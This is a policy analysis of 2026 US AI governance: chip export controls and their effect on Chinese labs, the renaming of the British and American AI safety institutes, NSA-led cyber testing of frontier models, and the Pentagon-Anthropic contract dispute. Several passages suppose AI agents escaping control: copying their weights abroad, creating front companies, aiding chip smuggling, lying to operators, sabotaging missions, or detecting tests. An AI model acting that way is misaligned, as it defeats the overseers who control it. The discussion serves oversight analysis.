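The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Agencies rarely announce that someone else wrote their regulations, so this suggests a struggle over who controls chip policy, as one would expect under Allison's Model III. The evidence for securitization is weaker. Officials now call these chips "super intelligence" technology and describe them as a matter of national security, but the measure that followed was a licensing rule open to public comment, though only after it took effect.

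### Effects on Chinese laboratories

Nobody has yet measured the November rule's effects. The best early evidence comes from unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot, one of China's leading AI companies, usually leaves about six months between major releases, and it expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. This is a forecast about the worst case, and Moonshot would benefit if officials abroad thought the rule too harsh.

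Another Chinese company, Z.AI, planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed that date. One source blamed this partly on better defenses against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. American companies built those defenses, so export controls don't explain that part of the delay. The same source thought the new chip rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later.

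The rule may also have affected the rental market. The price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell by 7 percent between the end of October and late November, to $7.19 an hour, and Asian data centers began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. Other things could have lowered the price. But if the rule did free up chips in those data centers, some of the computing power that Chinese laboratories lost will go to their American rivals.

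Banned chips have reached Chinese companies despite the controls, possibly on a large scale. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people, one of them a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with banned GB300 chips and using others in Thailand, probably to train its models. He also accused it of distilling an Anthropic model to build Kimi K3, which had impressed Silicon Valley the week before. Moonshot didn't respond to requests for comment, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

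A Chinese company built Kimi K3, an excellent model, despite four years of controls, which suggests that the controls don't work. But if Kratsios is right that the company needed banned chips and an American model to do so, the controls would probably work if the government enforced them.

Chinese companies have also found substitutes. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs as well as models three or four times its size. If that is true, clever design can replace some of the missing hardware. Chinese chips are also replacing some of it. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, they dominated the Chinese market by August 2026, and the H200 had probably come too late for Nvidia.

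### What China's security agencies have done

Beijing has put its own limits on American chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip contained a back door, which Nvidia denied. When Washington allowed sales of the H200, China issued import licenses case by case, beginning with ByteDance and Tencent. James reports that each company's American allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. This restriction protected Chinese chipmakers at home while letting the AI companies use Nvidia's products abroad. Three months later, the American rule on remote access targeted foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies.

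According to press reports in early 2025, Chinese authorities also told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid traveling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. American deemed-export rules reflect a similar fear that people will carry valuable knowledge abroad.

The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, has publicly warned that an AI agent with broad access to a computer could leak sensitive files, or that an attacker could take it over. Allison's Model II would predict these security concerns from an agency whose routine work is catching spies.

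In February 2025, the Communist Party and the government revised China's National Emergency Response Plan, which now lists AI security incidents among the emergencies officials should prepare for, alongside others such as epidemics and cyberattacks. The plan is relevant to alignment because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so it could cover an AI system that goes wrong by itself as well as one that somebody attacks. An emergency plan gives officials a routine to follow, although one line in a national plan is far from a rehearsed response. The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI incidents, despite the chip dispute.

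### Buying time or speeding up the race

The safety argument for chip controls is that a larger American lead gives American developers time to work on alignment before a rival catches up. Amodei makes a version of this argument in his essay. Fewer chips in China would probably also mean fewer AI agents there, whatever their aims. Distillation is relevant to safety too, because a company that copies a model's abilities from its answers might not copy its safeguards.

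The argument holds only if someone uses the extra time to make AI safer. If the controls delayed Moonshot's next model by six months, an American company could use that time to test its own model, or to sell it and train the next one. The chip rules don't require either. There is no public record of an American laboratory slowing down, or moving staff to alignment, because the controls had given it a longer lead. The controls may have created an opportunity for alignment research, but there is little evidence that they have helped it.

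Critics reply that the controls intensify the rivalry and push China to make everything itself. Fergusson and colleagues describe an old version of this objection, that a control hurts American sellers without stopping a buyer who can get a comparable product elsewhere. Congress has told officials to consider this since 1969. Nvidia often makes the argument, and it has as much commercial interest in doing so as Anthropic has in arguing the opposite.

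China was trying to make its own advanced chips well before the controls began in 2022, but they probably strengthened that effort by making Nvidia an unreliable supplier. In 2026, China rationed the H200 after Washington offered it, which suggests that loosening the controls won't undo this. Alternating between tightening and loosening them may therefore have been worse than doing either consistently, because each restriction gave Chinese companies another reason to buy at home and each relaxation gave them more computing power.

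The effect on research contact is harder to measure. Travel limits and deemed-export rules make it more difficult for Chinese and American researchers to meet and compare results, including results on alignment. But there is no before-and-after count of papers like the one for anthrax, so it is plausible but unproven that these restrictions have crowded out research contact.

### If the agents already existed

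If the agents were running in an American data center, controls on chips would be irrelevant, and officials would worry about the weights leaving the country. They would first need to restore the control on exporting weights that they have just repealed. They could do that quickly by reusing the old text, and the November rule took effect three days after the bureau filed it. A new control would bind the company, which would want to keep its weights anyway, but would do little to stop a foreign spy, who would already be breaking more serious laws.

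Foreign customers would be a separate problem. When someone in another country gives the agents a task over the internet, the answers leave the United States but the weights don't. The bureau has struggled for years with rented computing, and this is harder because it can't restrict the service by controlling chips that are already in the country. Officials might have more success asking the company to cut customers off, much as the NSA reportedly asked for a pause in code-breaking research.

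Deemed-export rules would have a stronger effect inside the country. If the bureau put the methods behind the agents on its control list, the company would need a license before sharing them with many of its foreign employees, depending on their nationality. Licenses took an average of 62 days in 2025. In that time, agents working at ten times human speed would do 620 days of human work, while some of the people best able to check the agents' aims waited for permission to examine them. This is probably the most direct way an export-control office could harm alignment research.

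If the agents were running on American chips in a third country such as Malaysia, the bureau would have leverage, because the data center's owner would want more chips and continued access to controlled software. But this leverage works slowly, because the November rule gives existing operators 90 days. An owner with 50 million superhuman workers might also decide that it no longer needed American suppliers.

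The controls would have the least effect on agents already running inside China. Officials couldn't remove the chips already there, only make it harder to add more, which might limit how fast the population grew. Even that limit might not last, because the agents could look for ways to run more copies on the same hardware or help design better Chinese chips. They could also help with smuggling. The bureau added 142 companies and other entities to its main blacklist in 2025, and capable agents could probably set up that many front companies in a day.

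All of these tools assume that a person or company decides to export something and fears being caught, which can bring up to 20 years in prison. In a loss of control, where agents act against their operators' wishes, an agent might copy its own weights to a server abroad without applying for a license. The bureau could then prosecute only the company, which had tried to keep the weights in the country.

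## Who tests frontier models: from safety institutes to the NSA

Officials can restrict a dangerous AI model only if they know it is dangerous, so somebody has to test it. In 2023 the British and American governments gave this job to small civilian offices with "safety" in their names. As of 2026, the NSA has the leading role in the United States. The British office has since replaced "safety" with "security" in its name and runs a large fund for alignment research.

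### Two institutes with new names

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States announced its own the same week. Both were supposed to test frontier models before release, but they needed the developers' permission and could not stop a release. The British institute began as a task force with £100 million in funding, and its remit covered risks from biased answers to humanity losing control of AI. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that had a different name when it published the DES cipher in the 1970s. In late 2024 the two institutes published joint tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model.

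Both governments renamed their institutes in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February. Ministers dropped bias from its remit and told it to focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a name that includes neither "safety" nor "security". An earlier draft press release would have called it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership and left its duties largely unchanged, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reports that Lutnick complained people had used national security as a "guise" for censorship and regulation. A year later he ordered a company to restrict two models on national security grounds.

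By mid-2026 the two offices looked very different.

| | British institute | American center |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | about $80–90 million | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan |
| Staff | over 100 technical staff | less than a third of the British total |
| Reports on American models | continuing | halted in June 2026 |
| Alignment fund | £27 million, with partners | no equivalent |

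The British budget is inferred from two comparisons with the American center's. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the American center's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British figure. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds half of a $10 million government loan to the American budget and puts the British budget at almost six times that total. Congress gave the original American institute about $10 million in 2024, so its budget changed very little when it was renamed.

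The new name also did not reduce testing at first. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations of models, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. The center also published studies of Chinese models, including one on security flaws in DeepSeek's.

But the center's mandate has little to do with alignment. Under the current version, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page (the center changed its name again in 2026), staff are to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The mandate also covers "covert, malicious behavior", which is close to what alignment researchers look for, but only in adversaries' systems. The center has alignment expertise, since its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead model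 alignment at OpenAI, but the mandate makes little use of it.

### The British alignment fund

Five months after its renaming, the UK AI Security Institute launched a fund for outside researchers. Its *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) gives the fund's initial size as over £15 million. The fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute received more than 800 applications from researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries and chose 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000 each.

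These projects are alignment research in the strict sense, not security work. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Its researchers train the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive people or pursue a hidden agenda. A Stanford team is working on training methods whose results are easier to predict. Economists at Yale and MIT are applying the theory of incentives to AI systems and studying, among other things, what such a system should remember and forget.

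The British government provided only part of the money. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and others also contributed, so companies whose models the institute tests are helping to pay for its grants. The fund may not last. In February the institute promised a new round for the summer. By August it had closed applications and thought a similar program "unlikely" in 2026, though the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page mentions plans for other academic grants. The page gives no reason for the change.

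Still, neither the security label nor closer ties with intelligence displaced alignment work in Britain. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ became the institute's interim director, and the grants went out five months later. British officials seem to have defined AI security broadly enough to include alignment, much as American biodefense had included tuberculosis.

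The American center never had a security label. Its troubles began when security officials took over part of its job.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could autonomously exploit flaws in major operating systems and applications. The company withheld it from general release because attackers could have used it to find flaws faster than anyone could fix them. Instead it shared the model with 50 organizations, which used it to find and repair flaws in their software, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*. When Anthropic wanted to add 70 more, the White House objected, citing national security and doubting that the company had enough computing power to serve them all.

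The government's own access was haphazard. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported in late April that the NSA and CAISI had the model but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, did not.

Officials then considered several plans. On 4 May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported one that would have required the Pentagon to test any model before federal, state or local governments used it. The next day the Commerce Department announced that CAISI would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to those from OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had wanted fast innovation without guardrails. Later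 that month the department removed its web page about the new agreements without explanation. By then, according to Nextgov's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026), the White House was planning an order under which the NSA might handle classified tests.

The NSA already had some experience of this work from serving on a testing task force that the original AI Safety Institute had created, described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. It was one of several agencies helping a civilian office on that task force, but the new order would put it in charge.

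### Executive Order 14409

Trump was due to sign the order in May but rejected it hours before the ceremony. That draft would have given the government 90 days with a model before its release. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". The order he signed on 2 June allowed 30 days. David Sacks, a White House adviser who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, said the shorter period would let companies take part without delaying their releases. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) quotes both men. Trump's remark is unusually direct evidence of racing, because he explained his objection to a stricter testing plan by pointing to a rival.

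The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out a process with five steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set the score above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The NSA's director decides which models are above that threshold. The director has to consult other officials, including the national cyber director at the White House, but doesn't need their agreement.
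3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would qualify.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of infrastructure operators that might need such models.

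A final clause states that nothing in this part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing or government approval of new models.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model. The public might get it later, so the government could have more than a month to prepare for a general release. But the order gives nobody the power to stop a release, whatever the tests find.

The first two steps aren't voluntary. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out that a company that declines the program still can't refuse the label. It also can't see the benchmark, and the agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray warns clients that companies could, in practice, have to accept voluntary parts of the program too, such as review periods and a trusted-partner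 tier.

The order doesn't mention CAISI or contain the word "safety." The three lead agencies only have to consult NIST, CAISI's parent agency. They formally share the work equally, but the Treasury is a finance ministry, and according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. That leaves only the NSA in a good position to do the testing.

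Allison's models predicted this outcome quite well. An agency that specializes in computer networks received a new problem and defined it as a computer network problem (Model II), and there was an early fight over who was in charge (Model III). Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes the order as a win for Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Some of their colleagues thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

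### Reports halted and models withdrawn

Within a week of the order, Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model test reports while they implemented the order. The pause was still in place in November. In *CAISI Letter*, Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House to let the center publish again. He wrote that open findings help other researchers and that the center's reports had warned American companies about unsafe Chinese models.

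The pause seems to have at least one exception. The center's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, after the pause began. Perhaps officials were mainly worried about reports on American models.

In this documented case of crowding out, a research office lost its freedom to publish because security officials wanted secrecy. But the reports it could no longer publish were mostly about what models can do, with far less on whether they are aligned. The center also kept testing and doing research internally.

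On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming any licensing power, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, telling it to suspend exports of two newer models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and to keep foreign nationals from using them. The administration said it feared that Chinese or Russian intelligence services might get access. Anthropic shut off access to both models within days, as Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) reported.

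The center had apparently tested the model days earlier, but its results seem to have mattered little. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among people with influence over the president, including Bessent, Sacks and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 while the restrictions were in place. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to let the models return, and the administration later lifted the restrictions. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, again with little input from CAISI.

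The center could hardly have resisted, because it had almost no leadership. In April the White House had removed the center's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the science adviser (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Some critics fear that officials there will alter or tone down the center's findings to please the industry. Others think the move could bring the center more influence and money.

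### A secret framework

The agencies finished the testing framework on time, by 1 August, and briefed selected companies a few days later. The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* confirms that the tests cover only cybersecurity. Forlini's *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. The threshold, the covered models and the trusted partners are all secret, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Companies that weren't at the briefing have to decide whether to join without seeing the program's details, as Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted.

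The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the administration then declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The program is known to exclude open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. On the day companies learned this, Cairncross told a security conference that he wanted the whole planet to prefer American open-source AI, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The exclusion is a serious gap because testing before release matters most for open-weight models. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

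Later in August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at a conference, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* points out that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government system, or using a model to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba didn't say which companies were cooperating, or whether any had handed over an unreleased model. A separate national security directive in June had already required intelligence and defense agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay.

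VandeHei went further in the 6 December article that revealed the request to pause code-breaking research. He wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He compared this to a secret regulatory regime, but named neither the models nor a source. The public already knew of three cases, Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, so "several" might refer mostly to those. If there are others, an officially voluntary program has been working like a licensing system, without published rules or any obvious way to appeal.

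### Testing for hacking and testing for aims

A cyber benchmark measures what a model can do but doesn't test its alignment, or what it tries to do. The NSA's benchmark would flag a model that can break into almost anything, even if it reliably follows its operators' instructions, but would pass a mediocre hacker that lies to its operators.

The benchmark could still help alignment indirectly. A misaligned model can do more harm if it is good at hacking, so a cyber threshold is a reasonable way to choose which models need closer study. The government could also use its 30 days to look for deception, but the order doesn't require this, and officials will probably spend the time assessing the model's hacking ability.

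AI models learn from text on the internet, so a model's training data may include the questions from a published test, or the model may detect that it is being tested. Classifying the questions reduces both problems and gives attackers less information about what AI can do.

But secrecy also means that nobody outside can learn from the results or catch mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that research centers such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory check the NSA's work, since they have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. It also wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners. These changes would make the tests more reliable, but the tests would still cover only cyber capabilities.

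The British institute is a more open alternative. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none that CAISI found. The institute has close ties to British intelligence, so such ties don't rule out publishing findings.

The argument for having the NSA test frontier models is that it has the resources. Tens of thousands of people work at its Maryland headquarters, and VandeHei considers it the only federal agency with enough technical skill and staff to find the best models' weaknesses by attacking them. It can also test a model against classified networks, which a civilian office can't easily do. But there is no public evidence that the NSA employs many people who know how to look for hidden aims in a model. CAISI has excellent people but very little money. One bill before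 Congress would raise its budget to $20 million, and a draft of another would raise it to $100 million, but neither had become law by the summer. For alignment, it would probably be best if CAISI's specialists worked inside the NSA's secure facilities and were allowed to publish whatever isn't dangerous.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it wants to use the models it tests. According to *New York Times* reporting cited by Defense One, the agency has been experimenting with a version of Mythos to test the defenses of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The skill at breaking into computers that makes a model dangerous to most people also makes it useful to a spy agency. The NSA had a similar conflict over the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

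If millions of superhuman agents appeared in an American data center, this system might not detect them. The 30 days of access apply only when a company plans a release, so they wouldn't apply if it kept the agents for its own use. The company could ask the NSA for an assessment but wouldn't have to. If it did, the NSA would surely find that the agents exceeded the cyber threshold. Officials would then know that the agents could break into almost any computer, but not whether they would obey an instruction not to.

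## The Pentagon, Anthropic and the 2026 national security memorandum

The Pentagon usually writes the specification for a weapon, pays a contractor to develop it, and decides how to use it. But private companies built frontier models for other customers, and they have a say in the terms on which the armed forces buy them. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over those terms, and in June President Trump signed a memorandum that settled several of the disputed points in the government's favor.

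### Two limits in a contract

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the dispute began. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote it in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work, and in July 2025 gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

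The Pentagon's version, Claude Gov, had looser terms than the commercial one. Officials could use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The contract set those two limits, but Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical way to enforce them.

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

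Amodei explained Anthropic's position in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He didn't think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI makes possible surveillance that existing laws weren't written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He presented both limits as advice from people who knew how the models fail, and offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. But Anthropic also had a moral reason for the limits, since it believed that dropping them would betray its founding purpose.

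The Pentagon's main objection was to giving a supplier a veto over its decisions. Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that his concerns were "understandable", but that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who would never have a veto over it. Joel Thayer makes the same case in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but can't become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Michael also had a practical objection. He said Anthropic's leaders had stated in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If so, it is easy to see why officers objected, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company to grant an exception.

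The word "lawful" is the weak point in the Pentagon's argument, because the main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is a Pentagon policy that the department can rewrite without asking Congress. The directive allows such weapons but requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that senior officials review some systems before the military develops and fields them. Anthropic wanted a limit that the Pentagon couldn't change on its own.

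### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress had created in 2010 to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied that it was essential. Lin later counted this inconsistency against the government.

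Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Agencies started cutting off access that day.

Michael gave the justification afterward, in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a war, leaving the Pentagon to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and told him, "I think we are very close here."

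Anthropic gave the court unrebutted evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers must test any new version before it is installed. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust the company.

Securitization theory describes these events well. Senior officials presented a contract dispute as a threat to national security, the rest of the executive branch accepted that claim within hours, and exceptional measures followed. Allison's Model II explains the form of those measures, because the Pentagon used a procurement power it already had, though Congress had designed that power for a different kind of opponent.

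### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Lin ruled for the company on 26 March and again, more fully, on 27 August. She found that although the Pentagon could choose another supplier, the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and misused the 2010 law.

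The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the label, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). On 25 September it upheld the Pentagon's action two to one under a separate 2018 law. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that officials "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorized work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

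Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was about suppliers who might sabotage a product or steal data, and that its history concerned hostile states, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Samuel Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

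Since Anthropic can't change a model that the Pentagon has already installed, Katsas's fear makes most sense if it is about the next model. A company could train a new model to fail at certain missions, and the Pentagon's tests might not catch it. That is a reasonable worry, and it is close to alignment researchers' worry about hidden aims. The judges came close to making this connection at the hearing in May, where Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The Pentagon used this problem as a reason to exclude Anthropic, then replaced Claude with models from other companies that are just as unpredictable and opaque.

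The dispute also gave AI companies a bad incentive. They could see that Anthropic insisted on its limits and lost its Pentagon deal at about the time that OpenAI announced one. They may therefore ask for fewer limits next time, which would be a commercial form of racing. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safety provisions OpenAI had reportedly agreed to as "safety theater", but he had just lost the customer and wasn't neutral. Lin also found that the government's actions had chilled speech, though some OpenAI and Google employees were willing to file a brief supporting Anthropic.

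The Pentagon needed more than six months to replace Claude, which the president had publicly told it to drop. On 5 March its chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until 1 September, to remove the model. In September, the chief technology officer said that about 90 percent of the classified AI work had moved to other suppliers and that he expected the rest to move by the end of the month. The Pentagon could presumably disconnect a dangerous model faster, but only by leaving some of that work undone.

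### What the memorandum orders

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, three days after Executive Order 14409. It covers how the military and intelligence agencies buy and use AI, and has four "pillars":

- **Adoption.** Agencies must make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay".
- **Adaptation.** They should adapt commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and develop their own where commercial products don't suit the mission.
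- **Assurance.** The AI they use must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and no company may be able to switch it off.
- **Accountability.** They may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance.

The rule about switching off AI is the most direct response to the dispute. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can prevent the use of a system the military depends on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The wording doesn't make clear whether approval could permit all of these actions or only modification. If it could permit only modification, a company couldn't have an off switch even with permission.

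Agencies must also cancel contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policies. This applies to subcontractors too. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year but must report it to the White House within 30 days. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) tells contractors to expect all four pillars to become contract terms. The memorandum doesn't use the phrase "all lawful uses", so it isn't clear whether a company would break the policy merely by asking for limits like Anthropic's.

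Most of the specific tasks had deadlines 90 or 120 days after the signing.

| Task | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Update Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | 3 September |
| Issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems | 3 September |
| Issue a classified annex | 3 September |
| Plan for more computing power, including an AI test range | 3 September |
| Speed up purchases of advanced models from several suppliers | 3 October |
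| Form partnerships to protect AI companies from theft and distillation | 3 October |
| Write a joint strategy for AI risk management | 3 October |
| Submit standard methods for testing AI | 3 October |
| Research reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability | none |

Outsiders can't easily tell whether agencies met these deadlines, because the annex is secret and White House officials review the testing methods and risk strategy before publication. The updated weapons directive will probably matter most to the original dispute. Crowell & Moring thinks it could radically change how the United States approaches AI-enabled warfare.

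### Continuity or retreat

The memorandum replaced President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy organization EPIC, argues that the change removed real protections. EPIC points out that Biden's memorandum came with a framework that banned some uses of AI, required extra scrutiny for others and set minimum practices for managing risk. NSPM-11 has general language about civil liberties but no such framework. EPIC also objects that NSPM-11 refers to the rights of American "citizens", although the Constitution also protects noncitizens in the United States.

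*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, two experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, is less critical. Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon, sees "more continuity than change". Both presidents' memoranda make human commanders responsible for how the military uses AI, and the Pentagon was already expected to update Directive 3000.09. He is more worried about whether this administration will follow its own rules. He also asks how the country benefits from losing a leading AI company's talent and technology.

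Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum is mainly about dependence. In his view, the government relies on a technology that it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from", so it uses contracts to regain some control. He describes the policy as neither deregulation nor acceleration. His claim about acceleration is hard to accept, because the memorandum repeatedly states that its purpose is to accelerate the use of AI. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first.

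Horowitz is right about the principles, but EPIC is right that officials can't tell from them which uses to refuse. The governance policy due in September was supposed to provide some of that guidance, and EPIC made its criticism only four days after Trump signed the memorandum. Nguyen himself doesn't want the executive branch to decide alone what counts as unlawful surveillance. He thinks Congress should write that limit into law, which would also have answered one of Anthropic's two concerns.

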